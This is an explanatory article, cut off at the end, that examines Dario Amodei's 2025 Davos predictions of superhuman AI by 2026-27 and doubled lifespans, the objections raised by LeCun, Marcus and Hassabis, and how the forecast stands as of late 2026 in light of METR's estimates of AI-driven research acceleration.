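# Dario Amodei's January 2025 Davos predictions of superhuman AI and doubled lifespans, and their critics

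## What Amodei said at Davos and what the words commit him to

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In January 2025, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, he guessed that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. He also thought that such systems might make a century's worth of progress in biology in five or ten years, and that this might be enough to double the human lifespan.

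Both predictions have prominent critics. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes the kind of model Anthropic builds will never reach humanlike intelligence (Fortune, 2026). A few months before Davos, the public health professor S. Jay Olshansky, who works at the University of Illinois at Chicago, had complained about people who promise lives of 120 or 150 years. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* contrasted that complaint with Amodei's remarks.

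Amodei was a biologist before he moved into AI, where he had worked for about ten years by the time of the meeting. As a researcher at OpenAI, he co-authored *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper that helped justify the industry's spending on ever larger models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. He also sells the product whose future he was predicting. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI might do for the world, Amodei (2024) conceded that AI companies praising their own technology "can come off like propagandists", and gave this as one reason he had said little about the benefits before.

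Claude and ChatGPT are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In its basic training, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right answer slightly more probable next time. Developers then train the network further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

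Scaling laws describe how the error in those predictions shrinks as the network, the training data and the computing power grow. The 2020 paper found a power law. For computing power C, with the network and data sized to suit, the error L follows roughly

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent. (Researchers at DeepMind later revised how much data a model of a given size should have.) In this strict sense a scaling law concerns the prediction of text, which is some distance from skill at law or chemistry. At Davos Amodei used the term more loosely, for the observation that models "improve very fast on cognitive abilities" as developers pour in more computing power. The looser version is the one his forecast needs.

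### Three conversations in one week

Amodei spoke first to the Wall Street Journal, on 21 January, at the newspaper's Journal House in Davos. BGR's *Anthropic CEO Says Claude May Match Some Of ChatGPT's Key Features* names Joanna Stern as the interviewer. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* quotes at length his remarks about dates, which he hedged heavily. "I don't know if it'll be 2027," he said. He thought it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". He first described systems better than humans at almost everything, then narrowed this to better than "almost all humans". Systems better than all humans at everything, "even robotics", would come "eventually". Elsewhere in the interview he was "relatively confident" that models would gradually overtake people at almost everything over the next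 two or three years. He said that until recently he had not been sure AI could surpass human abilities at all, and that he was still unsure, but much less so.

On 23 January he joined a World Economic Forum panel with the heads of Pfizer, Uber and Salesforce, Ruth Porat of Alphabet, and Mark Rutte, the secretary-general of NATO. The recording is on the Forum's *Technology in the World* page, and Digital Watch's *Technology in the World* (2025) has a transcript. Uber's chief executive had just discussed the effects of self-driving vehicles fifteen or twenty years in the future. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, said that Amodei tended to speak of months where others spoke of years, and asked how fast the world was about to turn upside down.

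Amodei replied that he had grown more confident in the previous three to six months because models were starting to match PhD students in areas such as mathematics, programming and biology. He then forecast systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He called this "my guess" twice in one sentence and said he was "still not certain of it".

The lifespan remark, which made most of the headlines, came in the same answer. Amodei first said that the physical world, deployment cycles, laws and clinical trials for new drugs would slow such systems down. He prefaced his guess with "this is not a very exact science", then said AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in fields like biology in five or ten, "if we really get this AI stuff right". He supposed that a century of ordinary human research might double the lifespan, an idea he called "not at all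 crazy", and concluded that with AI "we may be able to get" there in five to ten years. The claim therefore rests on several suppositions, nearly all of which he qualified with a "may" or an "if".

The timeline for doubled lifespans also has a delayed start. Amodei said the "enabling technologies" were two or three years away, and in his October 2024 essay he wrote that "the 5-10 year clock starts counting" when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2026 or 2027, lifespans would double between 2031 and 2037.

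The third conversation was with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, at Zurich House. Zurich Insurance's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) lists "living to 150" among its topics. According to a viewer's paraphrased notes on the recording, *I would bet even odds that by 2037*, Amodei thought a twofold speed-up of drug development conservative, a tenfold one realistic, and a hundredfold one possible but less likely. He thought that with advanced AI by 2027, people might live to 140 or 150 by 2037. In the heading of the notes he bets even odds on this, but in the text he calls it possible, and we can't tell from a paraphrase which he meant. The 2037 date matches the later end of the window from the panel.

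Amodei also gave Bloomberg an interview that week, on 22 January. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says OpenAI's 'Stargate' Venture Seems 'Chaotic'* (2025) covers OpenAI's plans for data centres, a repealed executive order and chip exports to China, but includes no forecast about superhuman AI or lifespans. The interview is easy to confuse with one a year later, in which he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported. The Journal interviewed him again in January 2026.

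By then he was making stronger claims. Fortune reported that he told a Davos audience that month that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. In an essay published the same month and excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be only a year or two away. "Everyone" is a much stronger claim than "almost all humans", so it would be unfair to read the 2026 wording into his 2025 prediction.

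### What the headlines dropped

Reporters mostly got Amodei's words right but misstated how strong his claim was. Gizmodo wrote that AI "will" double lifespans, then quoted his hedged version in full and mocked the hedge. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* based the argument on what "AI today" can do, leaving out that it depends on far stronger future systems.

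The press also misreported the Journal interview. Windows Central's headline put robotics within three years, although Amodei had said "eventually". A later Windows Central article recast the same quotation as a claim that AI could be smarter than all humans by the following year. ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* put "AI smarter than humans as of 2027" in quotation marks and cut his remark that it could plausibly take longer. Criticism of a flat promise for 2027 therefore applies to the headlines rather than to what Amodei said. Even with the hedges, though, someone who says "my guess is 2026 or 2027" has named the outcome he thinks most likely, and if 2027 ends without it, the guess was wrong.

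### Powerful AI

What exactly was he guessing would arrive? Amodei dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and told CNBC that it was a marketing term. He prefers "powerful AI", and defined it in *Machines of Loving Grace* by a list of properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
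- It can use everything a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), and can order materials, direct experiments and give or take instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task of hours, days or weeks and go away and do it, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
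- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarized his forecast as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On the panel he contrasted this with a "virtual collaborator" that Anthropic was then developing, an office assistant "not necessarily smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" that could work for hours or days between check-ins. A good assistant like this would not fulfil the forecast.

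Anthropic's confidence about the date varied between documents. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it might take much longer. This gives an earliest date and no latest one, so hardly anything could refute it. Amodei's "my guess" on the panel is a stronger claim. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote in its advice to the White House on a national AI plan that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the accompanying blog post, Anthropic instead wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, which contains no such sentence.

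Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, discussed the mismatch in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He wrote that "we expect" suggests a probability above one half, while "could" might mean something like a quarter. He settled on about 50 per cent as a fair reading, and noted that a forecast at that level has a substantial chance of failing even if the forecaster is well calibrated. He also picked out the firmest sentence in the submission, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which sets a deadline of January 2029 without a hedge. Semafor reported that Amodei expected such systems to "reach consumers" as early as 2026, though neither text from Anthropic promises a public release.

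### Better than whom, and at what

The sentence from the panel is much looser than the definition. Two people could disagree about whether the same machine is "better than almost all humans at almost all things" while both using the words correctly.

A system could be better at mathematics than "almost all humans" and still be worse than every professional mathematician. If the phrase means 99.9 per cent of the world's eight billion people, the remaining 0.1 per cent is eight million, far more than the number of research mathematicians. Similarly, a machine that outdid 99 per cent of the population at each separate task would fit the literal wording of Amodei's Davos prediction, yet most skilled workers could still be better than it at their own jobs, because most of them are in the top 1 per cent at what they do all day.

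Amodei probably meant more than AI that outperforms the average person. He told the Journal that once AI is better at almost everything, societies will have to rethink how they distribute wealth and where people find meaning, because both now depend on work. That worry makes sense only if AI outperforms the people who hold the jobs. The lifespan argument also depends on the full definition, because a system slightly better at biology than the average person could not compress a century of research.

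Comparing an AI with novelists is harder because there is no agreed test. Most people have never finished a novel, so outperforming almost all of them would prove little. Outperforming good novelists would be a real achievement, but readers and prize juries disagree about who the good ones are. Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the White House avoids this problem by listing biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering but not writing. It also describes AI "matching or exceeding" Nobel winners, where the October 2024 essay said "smarter than". A system that proved new theorems but wrote dull fiction might therefore meet the March 2025 standard without meeting the earlier one.

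For a manager, the difficult phrase is "almost all things". Much of the job is messages, documents, calls and decisions, all of which the definition covers. But a manager also answers to a board, authorizes spending and has to be someone the staff will follow. If an AI made better decisions than the manager and the company still refused to put it in charge, Amodei would not count that as a failure of ability, since he listed laws and human institutions among the things that would hold back the benefits of AI after it had arrived. This is reasonable, but it means employment figures alone can't refute him.

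Greenblatt proposes testing the claim by what powerful AI could do if its owners chose to use it. On his reading, it could fully or almost fully automate AI research, do nearly all the remote work of scientific research in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from a computer. If AI systems are obviously incapable of all three by the start of July 2027, he would count Anthropic's prediction as false. His test is stricter than the panel remark, which allows until the end of that year.

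If "things" includes physical work, the forecast would require capable robots by 2027, because plumbing, nursing, cooking and construction make up too much of human activity to be the exceptions that "almost" allows. Nothing else Amodei said that week supports this reading. Powerful AI, as he defines it, has no body, though it could operate existing robots and in theory design better ones, and he named the physical world as one of the main things that slow progress. He gave no date for robotics, and his dated forecast is best read as covering work that a person could do through a computer.

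## The argument for superhuman AI by 2027 and the objections to it

Amodei gave the Davos panel his reasons in a few sentences, which Digital Watch transcribed, and he supplied a missing step when he came back to Davos in January 2026. Put together, his argument has four premises:

1. For ten years, models have become more capable in a fairly smooth way as developers have given them more computing power.
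2. By January 2025 the best models were approaching the level of PhD students in mathematics, programming and biology.
3. The improvement will continue.
4. AI that can write software and do research will speed up the development of the next generation of AI.

Without the premise that AI will speed up its own development, the argument still supports continued progress, but it gives much less reason to expect superhuman AI as early as 2027.

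### Ten years of improvement

Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that more computing power and more training tasks reliably improve AI at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, had disputed this idea since March 2022, when he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that a model can get better at predicting words without understanding them, and that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding. He compared them to Moore's law, the decades-long trend in computer chips, which arguably began to slow about ten years ago. Marcus (2025) repeated both points in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in Fortune on 19 February 2025.

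Amodei, too, calls scaling laws an observation. But the power law for text prediction does not support his use of the word "exponential" on the panel, because it describes steeply diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.05, halving a model's error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. Fast progress therefore depends on developers multiplying their computing power year after year, on better algorithms, and on small reductions in error bringing large gains in skill.

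Multiplying computing power costs money, and in January 2026 Amodei argued that revenue rises with capability. He said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025, and that it would be "crazy" if growth continued at that rate.

In an essay that same month, Amodei described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities behind the swings in public mood. Lockwood compared this to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it still holds. The complaint is fair, because the 2020 scaling law relates two quantities that anyone can measure, whereas "cognitive capabilities" have no agreed unit. A critic would therefore struggle to show that the broader increase Amodei described had slowed.

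### Models at the level of a PhD student

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a very different account of what these models could do in Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?*, an interview with Alex Kantrowitz released on 19 March 2025. He said users might feel that they had a PhD sitting next to them, but they actually had "a system with gigantic memory and retrieval ability". He thought LLMs were good at retrieving known solutions, but not at solving new problems or asking questions worth answering.

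Kantrowitz had opened by asking why models hadn't made discoveries, a question he took from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had argued that models have memorized a huge share of human knowledge, and that a moderately intelligent person who had done so would notice connections that lead to discoveries. LeCun answered that LLMs in their purest form can't invent new things.

This is hard to test with ordinary questions, as an example from the interview shows. In an earlier conversation, LeCun had Kantrowitz ask ChatGPT what happens to a sheet of paper held in both hands when one hand lets go. ChatGPT got the physics wrong. Two years later it answered correctly, and LeCun suggested that someone at OpenAI might have trained it on that question. He may have been right, but outsiders can't check. An unsolved problem is a better test because the training data can't contain the answer. If LeCun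 is right, LLMs will not solve such problems by new methods. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that AI systems had begun to tackle unproved conjectures by January 2026, which was already a difficulty for LeCun's objection.

Marcus objected that AI models were unreliable. In his Fortune article, he reported that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had given him a confident account of an earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle. The mathematician Daniel Litt had found serious fabrications in the output of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports.

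Such errors matter more to Amodei's forecast than to everyday use, because powerful AI has to work alone for days. If a system has an independent 1 per cent chance of making an uncorrected mistake at each step, it completes a hundred-step task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A system that notices and fixes its own errors does much better. Marcus predicts that larger models will continue to invent facts and reason badly, but he gave no error rate in the article, so a single wrong answer could always seem to confirm his prediction.

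### Whether the improvement will continue

People were already disputing this before Davos. In late 2024, reports circulated that larger models were improving less than their predecessors on hard tests. In his Fortune article, Marcus cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who said models were hitting "the same ceiling". He also cited Grok 3, which still made basic mistakes even though, according to Musk, it used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2.

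The comparison with Grok 2 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the 2020 power law, 15 times the computing power cuts the error in predicting text by only about 13 per cent, so we should expect a modest improvement. The comparison does support Marcus's worry that each further gain costs too much.

A couple of months before Davos, Amodei had responded to the talk of a wall at a conference covered in Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*, saying he had seen nothing out of character with the earlier trend. Another speaker there thought that training on ever more internet text had hit a wall, but that progress in AI had not. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), accepting that the wall existed "in a very narrow sense". But new models such as OpenAI's o3 also got better when they used more computing power after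 training, while working on an answer. Counting those gains, he thought improvement might even have sped up.

Marcus replied that companies were demonstrating this technique, known as test-time compute, on mathematics and coding, where they can generate huge amounts of verified training data. He doubted that it would carry over to the messy real world. Amodei continued to disagree. According to notes by zby in *Ingest*, he argued in an early 2026 interview with Patel that reinforcement learning improves with scale much as basic training does.

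Much of this disagreement is about the word "pure". Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, defined pure scaling as adding more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Amodei never promised that this alone would be enough. On the panel he spoke of more computing power "with small changes in the algorithms", and his definition of powerful AI allows for a different architecture and different training. So Marcus could be right about pure scaling even if Amodei is right about 2027. But if every new method counts as scaling, hardly any result could show that scaling had failed.

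The same ambiguity affects a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that over three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. That is substantial expert opinion against the idea that scale is enough, but it doesn't show what respondents expected from current approaches plus a few new ideas.

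### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of system. On the morning of 23 January 2025, he told a Davos audience that human-level AI would not arrive within two years, "like what some of people have been saying" (World Economic Forum, transcript of *Debating Technology*). According to the schedule in Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025), his session ended an hour before Amodei's panel began, so he can't have been answering the panel remarks, though he may have had the Wall Street Journal interview in mind.

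In March he told Kantrowitz there was "absolutely no way" that scaling up LLMs would lead to human-level AI. Using Amodei's phrase, he called the idea of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two years "complete BS".

He argues that LLMs lack four abilities that intelligence requires: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He thinks the underlying cause is that LLMs have no world model, an internal picture of how things behave that can be used to predict the effects of an action. People use such a model to plan, as when someone building a table works out the order of the steps in their head, without words, before starting.

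LeCun argues that text can't teach this, and offers a calculation. A large model trains on about 30 trillion word fragments of three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The child has therefore taken in as much data by sight in four years as the model has from nearly all the public text on the internet. The comparison is suggestive, but bytes are a crude measure because most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, whereas a page of a textbook condenses the work of many people.

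An obvious response is to train models on video, but LeCun says that predicting video frame by frame doesn't work. A language model assigns probabilities to only about 100,000 possible word fragments, and nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame. LeCun instead proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the scene and ignores details that nobody could foresee, such as which way a pen standing on its tip will fall.

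LeCun describes reasoning as a search through possible solutions in a mental model until one fits. LLMs instead write extra text before answering, or produce many answers for another program to choose from. He compared this to writing software by generating instructions almost at random and checking which programs run. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he added in July 2025 that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation for each response. This point is weak because a model does more computation when it writes a longer chain of reasoning, as LeCun had acknowledged in March. Memory is a more straightforward gap. An LLM's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training, so it retains nothing from a conversation unless other software stores the text and feeds it back.

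The argument from the physical world is strongest for robots, for which Amodei gave no date. LeCun also told the Davos audience that these methods had been "incredibly successful" with DNA and proteins, which like language consist of discrete units. That supports Amodei's case in biology. The argument about planning is a more serious objection to the forecast, because powerful AI must carry out long projects through a computer. According to Kahn, LeCun told a Davos audience in 2026 that he couldn't imagine building such agents without the ability to predict the consequences of their actions. He is wrong about this if agents built on LLMs come to handle long and unfamiliar projects reliably.

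LeCun also predicted that human-level AI would not exist by early 2027, and that a new kind of architecture might work in three to five years, between 2028 and 2030. He said that by January 2030 nobody "in their right mind" would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. His forecast for human-level AI ends in early 2027, while Amodei's runs to December 2027. If superhuman AI arrived in autumn 2027, both men would have been right about the dates, and the remaining dispute would be over whether an LLM had achieved it.

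### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus seems never to have replied directly to the Davos remarks. The Fortune article is about the whole industry and mentions Anthropic only in a list of companies following the same recipe. He did answer Amodei by name in a September 2025 post quoted by Mind Matters (2025), but that post was about a later forecast on coding, which he called "fantasy". Marcus has also conceded that the 2022 article did not anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work, though he defended most of the rest.

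His clearest commitment predates Davos by three weeks. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms of a bet. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. He wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarize it accurately
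- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
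- write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. A panel of judges chosen by both men will decide the outcome, and may take months to do so. Using a separate system for each of the ten tasks isn't allowed, though some tailoring is fine. The cost of a task should be modest, for instance a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. For the proofs, a later clarification proposed testing a system on 20 papers from different areas and requiring it to get all 20 right.

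The loser gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. At those odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's position would need to be at least 91 per cent confident of winning. But both men pledged to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result only determines which charities get the money, and the odds are weaker evidence of their beliefs than they would be in a normal bet.

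The bet's deadline matches the end of Amodei's window, and like his forecast, the bet leaves out physical work. An AI that managed the other seven tasks would still need to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery, the first two of which depend on taste. Brundage could win with a system that uses far more than pure scaling, so a loss for Marcus would not refute what he wrote in Fortune.

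### AI that builds AI

On 20 January 2026, in a Davos debate with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Amodei explained how AI could speed up its own development. He hadn't mentioned this when he discussed dates on the 2025 panel. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him of his forecast that a model would reach the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that he didn't think the forecast would turn out to be "that far off". He had imagined that models good at coding and AI research would help produce the next models, which would help produce the ones after that. He said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code themselves, and that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work in six to twelve months.

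He admitted that AI can't speed up every part of this loop, and named chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model. These steps limit how much faster the whole loop can go. Suppose, for illustration, that coding and analysis take up 60 per cent of the time between one generation of models and the next, and chips and training runs the other 40 per cent. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 of its old length, and development goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis took no time at all, it would go only 2.5 times as fast. Amodei thought the loop could take a few years to close, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

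Hassabis objected that coding and mathematics are unusually easy to automate because their answers can be checked. Software can test a program or verify a formal proof quickly, so developers can apply reinforcement learning to huge numbers of problems. A chemist may have to make a predicted compound to find out whether it works, which takes far longer. Hassabis also thought that models still could not come up with a good question or theory. He called this "much much harder" than solving an existing problem, and suspected that one or two ingredients were missing.

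Amodei did not dispute that experiments take time, and had told the 2025 panel much the same about clinical trials. He said his disagreement with Hassabis over dates "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". He also acknowledged that Hassabis might be "just right" and he himself "just wrong".

His answer works better for AI research than for biology. Experiments on AI run on computers, and their results are often numbers that a machine can read. But powerful AI must also outdo Nobel winners in biology, and an AI that is brilliant at programming won't automatically be brilliant at biology. Amodei's argument depends on the improved AI learning science from far fewer experiments than people need. Hassabis left open how far engineering and mathematics could go towards solving the natural sciences.

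Hassabis put the chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities at 50 per cent by the end of the decade, and also said it was five to ten years away. These estimates don't quite match, since five years from January 2026 is 2031. No single outcome could prove a 50 per cent forecast wrong, but his prediction about the order of progress is easier to test. He expects AI to master coding and mathematics well before natural science, and to solve other people's problems before it poses important ones. He and Amodei both said that the thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems. If that fell short, Hassabis would look to world models and continual learning. These are close to the gaps LeCun lists, though Hassabis doesn't share LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end.

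### The charge of hype

Some critics dismiss the forecast because of who is making it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He was talking about the whole industry, but the description fits Anthropic. The company was negotiating a $2 billion funding round at a $60 billion valuation in the week of the Davos remarks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* (2025).

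Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes it clear what such an interest can show:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance he would say it if true ÷ chance he would say it if false)

If a chief executive who is raising money would predict superhuman AI whether or not it was coming, his prediction should neither raise nor lower our estimate of the odds. The argument's premises then need evidence that others can check. Suspicion is most useful for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Amodei's report that his engineers had stopped writing code.

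Hassabis also runs a company that sells AI models, and his forecast is years longer, so commercial interest can't explain everything, although Google has other income and Anthropic depends much more on investors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered Barfield the less cynical explanation that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies developing them. If so, Amodei may be sincere, but agreement among people at AI companies is weaker evidence than it seems, as is agreement among the academics who stayed away.

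The critics have interests too. When LeCun dismissed the "country of geniuses", he worked for Meta, a competitor of Anthropic. He has since founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, whose appeal to investors depends on LLMs being insufficient. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on arguing that scaling would fail. These interests don't prove the critics wrong, just as Amodei's don't prove him wrong.

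If Amodei's predictions are hype, the promised date should keep moving later. In early 2026 he told Patel that a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away, a range that runs into 2029. That is some movement in that direction, although he hadn't withdrawn the earlier date.

LeCun also accuses Amodei of being a "doomer", someone who expects AI to bring catastrophe. At Davos in 2025, he told the Financial Times that Amodei was "a little bit two-faced" for warning about AI while building it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *AI leaders reopen debate on risks of new technologies and Stargate project* (2025). On the social network Threads, he wrote that Amodei was either dishonest or had a "huge superiority complex", and was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*.

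The accusations of delusion and hype are in tension, because only the first implies that the forecaster believes his own forecast. Kersting reconciles them by treating the warnings as part of a sales pitch that the technology is so dangerous that only the people selling it can be trusted with it. But this claim about motive is not evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2027.

Amodei rejects the label. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he criticized "doomerism" as a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk, and at Davos in 2026 he said that catastrophe was a risk people could address by working together. He also said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline, but that he was carrying on because geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace and a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce.

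## How the forecast of superhuman AI stands in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no company has announced a system that meets Amodei's definition of powerful AI. He guessed that one would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and less than a month of 2026 remains.

In November 2025, Greenblatt thought there was about a 6 per cent chance of powerful AI by early 2027. His Redwood Research post that month proposed a test of what AI can automate by July 2027.

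### Greenblatt's milestones

Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt constructed some based on his guess at what its forecast implies. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which AI speeds up its own development. He then shortened its timetable to about 60 per cent of its original length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

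| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI's help | What AI can do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | no figure | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | no figure | Virtually all AI research |

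Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower. In his forecast, December 2026 would look roughly like the March row, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks nearly a day long.

His main reason was the trend in time horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and how often AI completes them. It fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or four times in five. Greenblatt extrapolated the trend to 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 3 hours at 80 per cent by the end of 2026. He halved METR's figures to allow for the messier work inside an AI company, which put AI at about 1.5 hours in October 2025. Getting from there to two working weeks (80 hours) by June 2026 would take

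log₂(80 / 1.5) ≈ 5.7 doublings in 8 months

or one doubling every six weeks. METR's original estimate was one every seven months.

He also expected trouble with the last few hard tasks, because AI might do nearly everything in engineering and still lack some skills that are difficult to train. METR compares AI with good engineers, not the best ones. Even if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress might speed up by only about 70 per cent. He thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away once engineering was fully automated.

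### How 2026 compared with the milestones

Time horizons grew faster than Greenblatt had assumed. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. At that rate, the three hours that his figures imply for October 2025 would grow to 48 hours by December 2026, three times his extrapolation but still far short of "many months".

That figure is an extrapolation too, and such lengths are hard to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's test suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, even after it was expanded in January 2026. More basically, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

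Greenblatt changed his forecast in the spring. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he described giving AI two huge software projects and getting what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work from it. AI did well because it could write tests for its own code, run them easily and keep fixing what failed. He thought the 50 per cent horizon was already between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. He had expected this horizon to be about four times METR's figure, and now thought it was about twenty times.

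Greenblatt therefore raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. In Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), released in August, he still expected this to happen only around 2030 or 2031, and expected AI to beat people at every job around 2033.

The strongest evidence for Amodei's forecast came on 5 November, after METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

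The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains.

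Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone.

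If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, explained why. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, models improve through more computing power as well as better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two or three times as fast to double the overall pace. Testing algorithms takes computing power too. If labour and computing power matter equally, the pace of improvement in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so

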